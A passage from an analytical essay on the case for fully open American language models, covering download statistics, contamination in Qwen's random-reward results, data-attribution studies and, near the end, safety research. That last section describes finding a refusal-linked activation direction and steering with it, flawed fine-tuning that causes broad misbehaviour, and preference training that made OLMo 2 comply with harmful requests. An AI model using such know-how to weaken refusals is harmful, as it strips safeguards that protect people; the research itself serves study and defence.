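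Lambert has since narrowed the claim, which makes it easier to defend. In an interview with Turing Post, he said that he does not expect open models ever to catch up with closed ones, and that they matter as "the engine for the next ten years of AI research". That seems right for universities. He lists how to give a model a stable character and how to control the length of its reasoning as neglected questions. An academic group can study these properly only on a model it can train, and few such groups could afford to pretrain one first.

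### The lost lead

By August 2025 American open models had fallen behind in quality, though Meta's Llama 3 had led a year earlier. The top ten open models on LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, all came from Chinese organisations. Adoption of American and Chinese models was still roughly level. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 models on Hugging Face, the main site for downloading them, and found that Chinese models were well ahead in adoption by spring 2026.

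| Measure | August 2025 text | ATOM Report |
|---|---|---|
| Total downloads, Chinese models | About 300 million | 1.15 billion (March 2026) |
| Total downloads, American models | About 300 million | 723 million (March 2026) |
| Share of new fine-tuned models built on Qwen | More than 40% | 69% (February 2026) |
| Share of new fine-tuned models built on Llama | 15% | 11% (February 2026) |
| Share of new fine-tuned models built on any Chinese model | 10–30% in early 2024 | 70% (February 2026) |
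| Chinese share of open-model use on OpenRouter | Not given | 72.7% (January 2026) |

OpenRouter passes users' requests to many models, and its figures measure the text those models processed or wrote. China's lead in fine-tuning comes almost entirely from Alibaba, whose Qwen models account for 69 of the 70 points.

Download counts are a poor measure of use. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, including those from automated software tests that fetch the same small model repeatedly. A company that downloads a model once and serves millions of customers counts only once. The fully open Pythia-160M had 13.4 million downloads by May 2026, and much of that probably came from scripts. Lambert and Brand acknowledge these problems and reply that fine-tuning and OpenRouter data show the same trend. The agreement is reassuring, but the OpenRouter data covers only the ten most-used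 open models each month, so it misses any developer whose users are spread over many models.

Totals also favour whoever makes the most popular small models, because models under 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of all downloads. To correct for this, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

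Here D is the number of downloads of model m in the t days after its release, C₁₀ is the same figure for the tenth-ranked model in size class b, and RAM is the "relative adoption metric". A score of 1 means the model matches the tenth-ranked one, and some American models score far higher. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 20.3 after 180 days, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super scored 19.4 after two weeks, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1. American models were also the most downloaded in four of the seven size classes in May 2026, including every class from 7 billion to 250 billion parameters.

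So the United States had not lost its lead everywhere. But two of those four leaders were Llama models from 2024, whose totals had been growing for almost two years. The research argument depends mostly on small models, which a university can afford to train, and Qwen has 44% of downloads of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

Fully open American models are a tiny part of this market. Ai2's models gained 14.8 million downloads between August 2025 and late March 2026. Qwen gained more than 600 million between September and March, about forty times as many.

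In summer 2026, Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* counted Chinese models in nine of the top ten places on OpenRouter. Meta returned to open weights in October, and Thinking Machines and Amazon released models over the next two months. Lambert regards Amazon's Ergo as the best American open-weight model in some time, though it still scores below Kimi K3.1 Pro. The premise still holds sixteen months after the first text, but by a smaller margin. The recovery has come almost entirely from companies that publish weights but withhold their training data. When Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026, none included the account of the training data that the Open Source AI Definition requires.

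### Whether research follows the models

Researchers tend to use the best model they can download. Lambert and Brand note that a small lead in performance can therefore become a large lead in adoption. This happened in research on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. An American team named the method in work that used Meta's weights, but most of the later research used Qwen.

Lambert concludes from this that a country whose models everyone studies will come to lead the research. He mentions mindshare, soft power and the close ties between some Chinese laboratories and universities, but gives no measure of how much a developer gains when outsiders study its model. An American professor who studies Qwen still trains American students and publishes results that anyone can read.

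Llama is the closest thing to a test of the claim that outside research gives a developer a lasting advantage, and it counts against that claim. Llama 2 had about six times as many downloads as the early Qwen models, and in autumn 2024 nearly half of new fine-tuned models started from Llama. If the claim were right, Meta should have had a lasting advantage. But Llama 4 was a disappointment, and Meta's share of open-model use on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to nothing by August.

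The speed of that fall also weakens Lambert's 2025 warning that the United States had to act before people formed stronger habits around Chinese models. Xiaomi released a model in December 2025 and had 27.2% of open-model use on OpenRouter by January. Users who switch that quickly can switch back to an American model when a better one arrives. Developers who fine-tune models switch somewhat more slowly, since Llama was still the base for about a tenth of new fine-tuned models after a year with few releases. But even among them, Mistral, Llama and Qwen have each led in turn since late 2023.

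Lambert has a better point when he writes that American researchers lack models that their country built and has "complete knowledge" of. A team that improves Qwen's mathematics can't tell how much of the result depends on what was in Alibaba's training data. An American open-weight model would pose the same problem.

### Gains from making models at home

Lambert mentions worries that Chinese models could contain backdoors (behaviour that only a particular input triggers), write insecure code, or give answers that reflect state censorship. He also compares offering Chinese models cheaply to dumping, which means selling exports below cost to ruin foreign competitors.

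Others have since put more weight on dependence. Microsoft (2026) published an industry letter arguing that open-weight models give Americans greater control over technology they rely on. The Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) backs calls for more American open models because such models promote competition through local control and lower costs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that developing more American open models was key to competing with China (Revell, 2026). According to Lambert, Amazon's chief executive told investors that customers want a good open model they can control and worry about depending on China in the long run.

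The dumping comparison only partly works. A steelmaker that drives out its competitors can raise its prices, but an AI developer that does the same can't take back a model that people have already downloaded. It can only offer worse terms for the next one. Some developers already do this. The Chinese laboratory Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under the permissive MIT licence. Lambert notes that GLM-5.3, from August, has a custom licence that requires a security review for companies above $10 billion.

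American developers change their terms too. Meta's newest open model has a revenue threshold, and Lambert's co-host Florian Brand describes Ergo's licence as revenue-sharing, with an acceptable-use policy. An American model would spare users some worries about the Chinese state but wouldn't guarantee them good terms. American open models also face domestic opposition. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes the two companies warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models, and notes that closed laboratories stand to benefit from stricter scrutiny of open ones.

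The case for making models in the United States is reasonable overall, but it supports releasing weights, not training data. A bank that wants to run a model on its own computers without a Chinese supplier can use Ergo or gpt-oss. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) is subtitled "A Safe Harbor for Open Weights".

### Concentrated investment

Lambert argues that many small projects cannot do the work of a few large ones. Leading models need large clusters, and a developer also has to run experiments during the main training run. Programmes that spread computing time among many universities, such as the National AI Research Resource, are useful for other things but can't produce a leading model. He also warns that the famous $5 million figure for DeepSeek V3 greatly understates the cost of developing such a model.

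The 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations of Marin's 535B run help to show what 10,000 chips would be for. An H100, the NVIDIA chip Lambert uses as his yardstick, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and large runs often achieve around 40% of that. At that rate the calculation is:

2.7 × 10²⁴ / (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 675,000 seconds, or about eight days

Marin's run took around eleven weeks. In the same period, a laboratory of the size Lambert wants could do several such runs, each with a different design, or train a much larger model. Most of the benefit would come from being able to make more attempts.

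Arcee is the main counterexample. *Tiny startup Arcee AI built a 400B open source LLM from scratch* reports that the company trained its models, the largest with 400 billion parameters, on 2,048 NVIDIA B300 chips. In Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models*, the company said it spent $20 million in total on four models in six months, including salaries and data. Slashdot reports Lambert's estimate that access to 10,000 leading chips alone would cost at least $100 million. Arcee had the equivalent of perhaps half the cluster Lambert describes, because a B300 does more than twice as much arithmetic per second as an H100.

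Arcee's result shows that a small company can train a very large model. But Arcee was aiming to beat Llama, which other models had already surpassed, and the company says it doesn't have "infinite retries". This is consistent with Lambert's view that leading models need more resources.

NVIDIA is a harder case for Lambert, because it has had nearly everything he asks for. More than 500 technical staff work on its Nemotron models, according to Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*, and the company makes the chips. Yet Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, writes that Nemotron has not yet accomplished the mission. He agrees there with Dylan Patel, a chip analyst who signed the ATOM appeal and now says the main constraint is talent, not money. So concentrated investment is probably necessary for a leading open model, but it doesn't guarantee one.

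The move from one laboratory to several also looks wise in hindsight, because a country that relies on one laboratory can lose its open models when one person leaves. Lambert wrote that post after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026, and he expects much of the company's support for open models to disappear.

### Published data and the missing premise

The campaign doesn't require published training data, although it has "truly open" in its name and "fully open models" in its subtitle. Its formal recommendation is for laboratories that train "open models". A laboratory could meet that recommendation by releasing only excellent weights, but Lambert later writes that the "best outcome" is for the models to come with training data, checkpoints, training code and permissive licences.

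The campaign's choice of evidence has the same effect. Lambert and Brand count any downloadable weights, whatever the licence and however little the developer discloses. Gpt-oss therefore counts as an American success, with 79 million downloads between July 2025 and spring 2026. The website added a list of thirteen American model builders in November 2025. Lambert describes only three of them, Ai2, Hugging Face and Marin, as making fully open models. The list also includes Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI, which mostly publish weights.

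This is the weakest part of the argument for anyone who wants fully open models. Users who want to adapt a model, avoid a Chinese supplier or pay less can do so with open weights alone. Even Lambert's evidence about research supports this. Most of the work on verifiable rewards used Qwen, whose training data Alibaba has not released, although researchers could have chosen Olmo. They evidently cared more about a strong starting model than about seeing the data. Chinese developers built their lead without publishing the training data for Qwen, DeepSeek or Kimi.

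The argument for open weights supports open training data only with another premise. Roughly, the premise is that some research, safety work or auditing needs the training data of a model more capable than today's fully open ones, and that the value of this work outweighs the drawbacks of publishing the data. Those drawbacks include weaker model performance where the best data is private, legal risk and help to rivals.

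Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) comes closest to supplying this premise. Ai2 grants that open weights give organisations choice and make them less dependent on a single provider, but argues that researchers also need the data, code and checkpoints. It gives examples of studies for which a fully open model was essential. These examples show that some questions need data, but researchers answered them with existing Olmo models, so they don't show that the country needs a much larger one. To show that, someone would have to name a question that researchers can't answer with a 32-billion-parameter model because it is too weak.

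Lambert's first premise also supports publishing data more directly, in a way he doesn't spell out. Developers can adapt an existing model if they have its weights, but they need training data to build a new one. With only NVIDIA's and Ai2's weights, AMD could have fine-tuned their models but would have had to find its own text to train Instella-MoE. If the United States needs several laboratories, published data makes each additional one cheaper to start, which is probably the best reason within the ATOM argument for releasing more than weights.

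### Whether publication helps rivals

The same data would also make it cheaper to start a new laboratory in Shanghai. Alibaba's engineers can download Ai2's training sets as soon as Stanford's can, and they can also read Marin's account of its failed experiments. Anyone who argues for releasing this data as a way to keep ahead of China has to address that access.

Olmo's data probably helps Chinese companies only slightly at present. Qwen's developers have already trained better models than Ai2 has, so they have little to learn from Olmo's web text. The scarce post-training tasks would be more useful to them. But Bessent told Congress that Chinese companies also distil closed American models, which means training their own models on the closed models' answers. Those closed models are much stronger than Olmo, and Ai2 would not stop the practice by withholding its data. The companies with most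 to gain from Olmo's data are newcomers, in any country, that have neither good data of their own nor the money to buy it.

The objection gets stronger if the campaign succeeds, because the full recipe for the world's best open model would be well worth copying. A Chinese laboratory with enough chips could use it and add private data. The American developer would get nothing comparable in return unless the Chinese laboratory also published its data.

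Lambert answers that the benefits of sharing go to the developer who shares, and he points to China as proof. Chinese laboratories gave away their weights and described their methods, and their lead grew. However, they kept their training data private, so their success can't show that giving it away would be harmless. NVIDIA is a better example because it publishes much of its data and sells chips to people who use that data, but few other developers earn money this way.

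The difficulty comes from combining two aims, faster science and an American lead. Lambert appeals to both, sometimes in the same paragraph. Published data speeds up science wherever its readers live, so someone who cares mainly about science can accept help to Chinese researchers as part of the benefit. But it serves an American lead only if Americans use it better than their rivals do, which gives someone who cares mainly about the lead good reason to prefer an American model with open weights and private data.

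### Why the models should be American

It isn't obvious that a model's nationality matters for science. An American researcher who needs a model with its training data can download Apertus today. It comes from a friendly country, and its 70-billion-parameter version is larger than any Olmo. It can also be hard to decide which models are American. The ATOM website lists Hugging Face among American builders, while Lambert and Brand count it as European. The website also treats the developers of K2 as a borderline case. They marketed one model as the "UAE DeepSeek" but work in the United States.

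Apertus is a poor substitute for some purposes, since it is too weak at mathematics to be a good choice for studying advanced reasoning. That is a reason to want a better fully open model, but the Swiss could build one too. Supporters of the campaign can appeal to trust, continuity of supply and skill to explain why Americans should build it.

Trust is a good reason to prefer American open-weight models to Chinese ones, because users have to rely on the company that trained the model and so care which government can pressure that company. With a fully open model, anyone can search the training data for propaganda or retrain a small version without a suspicious source. Nobody can check trillions of tokens thoroughly, and a defence agency may insist on an American supplier anyway. But for most users, publishing the data makes the developer's nationality less important. Trust is therefore a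 reason to want a model that is either American or fully open, but a much weaker reason to demand both.

Continuity of supply is a more practical concern. The White House and Congress considered proposals to ban or severely limit open-weight models in July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, according to the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI*. Washington decided against a ban, but one aimed at Chinese models would have cut American researchers off from new versions of the models they use most. Apertus carries less of that risk, but its users depend on Swiss priorities. American users had no say when the team cut short training of its latest 70-billion-parameter model. American developers are not reliable either. Meta's open releases stalled after Llama 4.

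Published training data protects users better than the developer's nationality does. Nobody outside Alibaba could rebuild Qwen if the company stopped releasing it. If the Swiss stopped work on Apertus, an American laboratory with the necessary chips and expertise could carry on from their data, code and checkpoints.

Those people are the best argument for building at home. Engineers learn to train large models by doing it, and reading about another team's run is a poor substitute. The United States has many people with this experience, but most of the best ones work for closed companies that let them publish little of what they learn. A fully open laboratory would let its staff teach openly and would give students real training runs to work on. An open-weight laboratory would also train its staff, but it would have to keep part of their work secret, including how they choose and prepare data.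 Some of these engineers would later leave for closed companies that pay more, but the country would still have more people who know how to build a large model and are free to explain it.

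## Research questions that need the training data

The scientific value of fully open models depends on how many research questions require the training data. Many can be answered with much less access. Researchers can learn some things by prompting a commercial chatbot, and much more by downloading a model's weights.

### Four levels of access

Access through an interface is enough to study the service itself. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same test of recognising prime numbers. Performance differed by up to 60% between versions. The team had to query the models to find this out, because OpenAI has not always announced its changes.

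Researchers need a model's weights to study what happens inside it. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines how Alibaba's Qwen models produce memorised answers to published mathematics problems. The researchers altered the activity of individual layers and neurons and watched how the answer changed. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as showing that the middle layers retrieve the memorised answer and the later ones adapt to it. This experiment could not be run through an interface, which returns only the finished text.

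Researchers need checkpoints to find out when a model learned something. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) uses false-belief tests to track Olmo 2 models of several sizes over the course of training. In each test, the model reads a short story about a character who is mistaken about something the reader knows, and has to predict what the character will do. Performance on these stories and on matching ones with a true belief diverged during pretraining. With only the final weights, researchers could have measured this gap but not determined when it appeared.

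Researchers need the training data itself to study what a model learned from. *Model See, Model Do?* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model that saw a programming bug in training is more likely to repeat it. The team had 16,899 pairs of Java bugs and their fixes, but very few models to test. Only two of the 50 best models on a public coding leaderboard had open training data, and both were versions of StarCoder2. The team used the StarCoder2 family and two other models trained on the same 68-terabyte collection of code.

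The team looked up each bug and its fix in a 90-gigabyte index of the collection. Ignoring spaces, the index records one 50-character passage from every 50 characters of each file, so a snippet must be at least 99 characters long to be certain of containing a recorded passage. The team padded shorter snippets with the surrounding code. For 67% of the pairs, neither version was in the training data. When only one was, it was more often the fix. Even so, the models wrote the buggy line far more often than the fixed one. They wrote it even more often when the bug was in their training data, while having the fix there barely helped.

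With only the weights, Al-Kaswan and colleagues could have found that the models write bugs, but not that they do so more often when the bugs appeared in their training data. This evidence is a correlation, because a bug that many programmers copy may also be one that a model would easily write without having seen it. To test whether exposure is the cause, researchers would have to remove the buggy files and train the model again, which requires the published data and a lot of computing power.

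### How much openness reliable inference requires

Michaelov and colleagues argue that most scientific conclusions about closed models are unreliable, for three reasons. The first is that the model may change or disappear. The versions of GPT-3.5 used in the prime-number study are no longer available, so nobody can repeat the study.

A commercial chatbot also combines a language model with other parts, which may include hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator. If it does well at arithmetic, a researcher can't tell whether the answers came from the model or the calculator.

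Finally, text output leaves out information that many tests need. Suppose that in a story, Marissa forgets her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something instead. A good way to test whether a model's text fits the physical world is to check that it gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water". Most closed services don't reveal these probabilities. Asking the chatbot to state them doesn't help, because a model has no direct access to its own output probabilities.

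By this argument, closed models are suitable for only a few purposes. Researchers can use them to show that some system can do a task, or to produce a solution that people can check, such as a mathematical proof. Closed models are also the right choice for studying how the public uses commercial products. Michaelov and colleagues think that researchers can evaluate and compare closed models only in principle, and cannot study their internal mechanisms.

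Open weights solve all three problems, because a researcher can keep a fixed copy, run it without the other components and read every probability. So the paper asks mainly for weights, not data. It makes an exception for questions about the role of training data, which often also require the data, checkpoints or gradients (the changes to the weights that a piece of text would cause in training). It advises researchers to choose the most completely documented model they can, and names Pythia, Olmo and Hugging Face's SmolLM.

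Most of the paper's argument is a reason to use Qwen instead of ChatGPT, so it supports fully open models less than its title might suggest. However, the paper overrates open weights in one respect. It rates them as sufficient for evaluating and comparing models, but later warns that an unknown overlap between training and test data can badly distort results. These statements are consistent only if "evaluating" means recording a model's outputs. Most people who read a test score want to know how good the model is at the task, and for that they need to know whether the answers were in its training data.

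### Why Qwen improved when rewarded at random

Research on Qwen's mathematics shows how much trouble this can cause. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. When correct answers were rewarded, the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 29.1 points. When the team assigned rewards at random, the score still rose by 21.4 points.

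The finding cast doubt on much other work, because researchers had been testing new training methods mainly on Qwen. If random rewards can add 21 points, the model may have learned nothing from a new method that adds 20. Llama and Olmo 2 improved little or got worse with the same training, according to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026).

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blamed contamination. They gave models the first 60% of each test problem and counted how often the models completed the rest word for word.

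| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems. Its recall was zero on the last two tests in the table, which date from after the model's release. This pattern is very hard to explain unless Qwen's training data contained many of the older problems.

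Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved Qwen's performance on these problems, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They concluded that random rewards only help Qwen recall what it has memorised.

*Spurious Rewards* gives another explanation, based on a limit in the training method on how far one update can change each token's probability. If the limit is 20% of the current probability in either direction, a token at 90% can never reach the upper limit of 108%, so the limit restricts only decreases. A token at 1% can reach the limit both ways. Random rewards push up and down about equally often, so common tokens get a small net push upwards. This strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, and Qwen tends to reason in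 a style that resembles computer code, which works well for mathematics.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead attributes the gains to the model's strength. A model that is usually right produces few wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce, so it suffers less damage. Part of the gain may also come from an unfairly low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen did much worse when they put questions in its official chat format, and that much of its apparent improvement only brought it back to its score without that format. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes a similar problem in seven papers on reinforcement learning. Another team found that the papers had understated how good the models were before training.

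Wu and colleagues gave strong evidence that Qwen had memorised test problems, but this doesn't prove that memorisation caused the 21.4-point gain. Researchers outside Alibaba can't determine the cause from Qwen's weights. They could test whether memorisation was responsible by training Qwen twice, with and without the test problems, and then applying random rewards to both versions, but they would need the training data. With the data, they could also count the copies of each problem, check whether solutions came with them and look for reworded versions. They can't use the weights to rule out contamination either, because a model may benefit from a problem that it never recites.

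The newly generated arithmetic is an imperfect substitute for this experiment because it removes contamination but also changes the task. Evaluating a long expression is quite different from solving a competition problem, and random rewards might have failed for that reason. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports similar effects on logic tasks that showed no sign of contamination but suited the models well, and concludes that contamination is not necessary for these effects. But it also had to infer what was in Qwen's data without access to it.

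### The same experiment with known data

In late 2025 Ai2 released a version of this experiment with public data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) notes that the leading open benchmarks for this kind of reinforcement learning all used models with undisclosed training data. Ai2's alternative, RL-Zero, starts from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model and comes with 13,300 mathematics problems. The researchers compared the problems with the pretraining data and the tests, removed overlaps, and dropped problems that the model already solved in all eight attempts.

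When Ettinger and colleagues rewarded correct answers, scores on AIME 2024 and 2025 rose sharply over the first few hundred steps and then more slowly. No benchmark improved when they rewarded answers at random, and some scores fell. They treat this as evidence that they had removed the test problems from the training data.

The search through the data is better evidence that the data is clean than the random-reward run is. Olmo 2 had not improved with random rewards in earlier studies either, and in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* its accuracy stayed low after training that rewarded incorrect answers. Olmo 3's lack of improvement may therefore have more to do with how it tends to respond than with clean data.

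Mao and colleagues later found that random rewards can work on Olmo after all. They took checkpoints of Olmo 2 7B from different points in its training, gave each one 500 steps of reinforcement learning, and tested it on newly generated arithmetic word problems.

- After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, the model barely improved with either kind of reward. The average gains were 0.4 points with correct rewards and 0.5 with random ones.
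- After 3.9 trillion tokens, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points from a start of 2.5%. Random rewards added only 4.3.
- Just 5 billion tokens into mid-training, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points to a starting score of 13.5%.

The last result is less solid than its average suggests, because four of the eight runs, which reached between 59% and 77.5%, account for most of the 26.8-point gain. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain, and it exceeded 10 points at only three of them. Still, some runs improved greatly on problems whose answers the model could not have memorised.

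Two further experiments suggest that this happens because random rewards bring out a skill that the model already has but rarely uses. Mao and colleagues trained the last pretraining checkpoint and the first mid-training one on the same set of answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the older checkpoint, the older checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the newer one gained 4.5, with one run reaching 80%. Both trained on the same answers, so answer quality can't explain the difference. The team also replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still asked the model to solve a mathematics problem and show its reasoning, the best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without that instruction, accuracy never went above 23%.

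Mao and colleagues saw large gains from random rewards late in Olmo 3's mid-training as well. So Ettinger and colleagues' negative result doesn't hold for every task, and a model's response to random rewards isn't a reliable test for contamination.

The change in Olmo 2 came just after Ai2 switched to its mid-training data, which suggests investigating that data next. Because Ai2 published the data for both stages and the checkpoint between them, anyone with enough chips can repeat mid-training without the mathematics, for example, and see whether the change disappears. Ettinger and colleagues have already made one comparison of this kind. They applied reinforcement learning to two early models with different mid-training data, and the one whose data had too little reasoning text did not develop longer chains of reasoning.

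The Olmo results show that random rewards can work without contamination, but not how much of Qwen's gain came from memorised problems. *Checking the Checkers* still called that question open in October 2026, and it will probably stay open unless Alibaba releases the training data.

### Where an ability comes from

Published data also lets researchers work backwards from an ability to the text that produced it. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, asked which parts of Olmo 3's pretraining data support its social reasoning, meaning its grasp of people's feelings and intentions. For each document, they estimated how training on it would shift the model's weights. They then compared that shift with the one that would improve the model's answer to a test question. In simplified form, the influence of document d on question q is:

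influence(d, q) ≈ g_q · H⁻¹g_d

Here g_d and g_q are the gradients for the document and the question, and H adjusts for how sensitive the model is to changes in different directions. A positive score means the document supports the answer.

The corpus has about 1.26 billion distinct documents, too many to score, so Matlin and colleagues sorted them into 576 categories (24 topics times 24 formats) and sampled up to 10,000 from each. They scored the samples for four tests and averaged the scores by category. The categories that mattered for social reasoning were very different from those that mattered for science reasoning, scientific knowledge and social-science knowledge. Category scores for social reasoning had correlations of 0.22 or lower with those for the other three tests, whose correlations with one another were between 0.76 and 0.86. Conversational writing was especially important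 for social reasoning.

The team then tested whether these categories mattered by training the model to "unlearn" documents from them. Unlearning the influential documents lowered the social reasoning score by 1.6 points more than unlearning random documents on the same topics, a small but statistically significant difference (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 2.2). Two of the other tests showed no clear difference, and for science reasoning, unlearning the random documents did slightly more damage. The method therefore passed a causal test for one ability out of four, in one model. Retraining from scratch without the documents would be a stronger test, but far more expensive.

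Someone with only Olmo's weights could compute the same scores for any text on the web, but would not know whether the model had trained on it. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) is right that the study needed a fully open model. The study also needed about 37,000 hours on leading chips, which would cost about $74,000 at $2 an hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues assume for an older chip.

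Searching the training data for phrases that appear in a model's output takes less computation. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applies this method to Olmo 2's answers to moral questions in several languages, and finds that answers in different languages match different sources and stages of training. These matches are harder to interpret than influence scores. The paper notes that text from later stages is full of explanations written in the style of an assistant, so it may match because of its wording, even if the model learned its moral views earlier.

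### Building a different kind of model

Sometimes researchers want the training data but have no use for the weights. *SwaFlow* (Oba, Mizuki and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese project on an experimental type of language model that gradually turns noise into text instead of predicting one token after another, so Olmo's weights don't help build it.

The team trained models in four sizes, from 150 million to 3 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's data. For the three smaller sizes, they also trained a conventional model on the same text in the same order, so any difference between the two must come from the design. They released 386 saved training states, and their code can list the documents that went into each one.

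Before any post-training, the conventional models did much better. The smallest averaged 48.1% on a set of multiple-choice tests, while the 3-billion-parameter noise-based model averaged at most 43.4%, and guessing would give 37.5%. The saved states helped the team find one reason for the gap. The standard training method never used passages that were partly clean and partly noisy, which is the kind of input a model gets when it continues a prompt. Adding a short training stage with such passages improved models of every size. Ai2's licence also let the team redistribute the text, so other groups can check the whole comparison.

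### How many researchers use fully open models

Most researchers still choose open-weight models. Nobody seems to have counted how many published studies use fully open ones, so the evidence is indirect. Ai2's models gained about a fortieth as many downloads as Qwen over roughly the same months. Ettinger and colleagues also complained that every leading benchmark in their field relied on models with undisclosed data, which is a fair indication of what researchers in that field prefer. Datasets may be used more widely than models, since AMD and the SwaFlow team both trained new models on Ai2's data, but model download counts don't include that use.

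Ai2 lists outside studies that used its releases, on subjects from gaps in medical knowledge to the reuse of human-written text. Among earlier examples, Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* describes a Johns Hopkins team's finding that models often lack knowledge that their stated cutoff dates imply they have. *Watching an LLM learn math skills* (2025), also from Ai2, describes a Stanford study based on the American school curriculum. Ai2 selected these successes itself, so they show that such research exists but not how common it is.

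Even researchers who care about openness often use the word to mean open weights. Stoltz and colleagues advise social scientists to start with small, open models, partly so that others can repeat their work. They list training data as a consideration, but their table of 23 model families shows only whether each offers weights, an API or a chat interface. That information is usually enough for someone who wants to classify thousands of newspaper articles repeatably.

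Choosing the stronger model is often good science too. Shao and colleagues discovered the random-reward effect using only open weights, and they might have missed it if they had worked only on Olmo 2, which hardly responded. Fully open models were more useful afterwards, when researchers wanted to explain the effect, which would have been difficult with Qwen alone.

Most of the studies that needed training data used models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, but *One Model, Many Morals* used one with 32 billion. Research that traces abilities to training data is limited more by computing power than by the supply of models. If the cost grows in proportion to model size, repeating Matlin and colleagues' study on the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 would cost about $340,000, which few university groups could pay. A larger fully open model would be more useful for checking whether findings from small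 models hold at larger sizes than for tracing abilities.

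## What released data changes for safety research

Tracing Olmo 3's social reasoning through its pretraining data was expensive, but safety researchers can sometimes trace an unwanted behaviour for a few hundred dollars. Some unwanted behaviours arise in post-training, where the datasets are thousands of times smaller. Researchers who have the data can look for the examples that caused the behaviour, remove or change them, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour goes away. With only the weights, they can find the behaviour and often suppress it, but they can't run that test.

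### What weights alone allow

Much safety research needs only the weights. Anyone who has them can send the model thousands of harmful requests and count how often it complies. They can also average the model's internal activity over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, then subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is a direction linked to refusing. Adding this direction to the model's activity as it writes makes refusals more frequent, a technique called steering.

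Researchers can also fine-tune a model on deliberately flawed data. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen and Bruce W., 2026) notes that a narrow flaw in the data can sometimes make a model misbehave broadly, and that reading the data often isn't enough to tell whether it will.

Researchers can compare a model's weights from before and after a stage of training to see what that stage changed. *Where do LLM values come from*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tracks the values of Olmo 3 7B through each stage. Training on example answers made the model safer, and preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, then made it less safe. When a developer has fine-tuned a model on a narrow subject, researchers can sometimes identify the subject from this kind of comparison, because the change in internal activity appears even on unrelated text.

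A large, varied dataset is much harder to infer. *WildTrace* (2026) reports a test of a detection method on Olmo 3, whose public preference data let the researchers check the results. The method compares how much more probable each answer in a preference pair became during training. Its average score was at most 0.525, where guessing gives 0.5. When set to wrongly flag 5% of unseen pairs, it caught at most 6.3% of the pairs used in training. So even someone who has the exact pair can barely tell from the weights whether the developer trained on it.

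### How data attribution works

*Concept Influence* (2026) defines a training example's influence on a behaviour as how much the behaviour would change if the example had more or less weight in training. Measuring this directly means retraining the model without the example, which is impractical for hundreds of thousands of examples. Researchers therefore rank the examples using an estimate that takes less computation, then retrain only a few times, leaving out the highest-ranked examples.

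One way to rank them is to compare internal activity. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) starts from a fault in OLMo 2 7B. When someone asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor, the model refused. When the request also set a limit of 50 words, the model still refused before preference training but often complied afterwards. The researchers traced the fault in five steps:

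1. They collected 150 harmful requests of this kind that the model had refused before preference training and answered after it.
2. They ran both answers to each request through the earlier version of the model and subtracted the average activity for the refusal from that for the harmful answer. The mean of these differences represents the change in behaviour.
3. They did the same for each of the 378,000 preference pairs, subtracting the rejected answer from the preferred one.
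4. They ranked the pairs by how closely their difference pointed in the same direction as the change in behaviour.
5. They removed the top 30,000 pairs and repeated the preference training.

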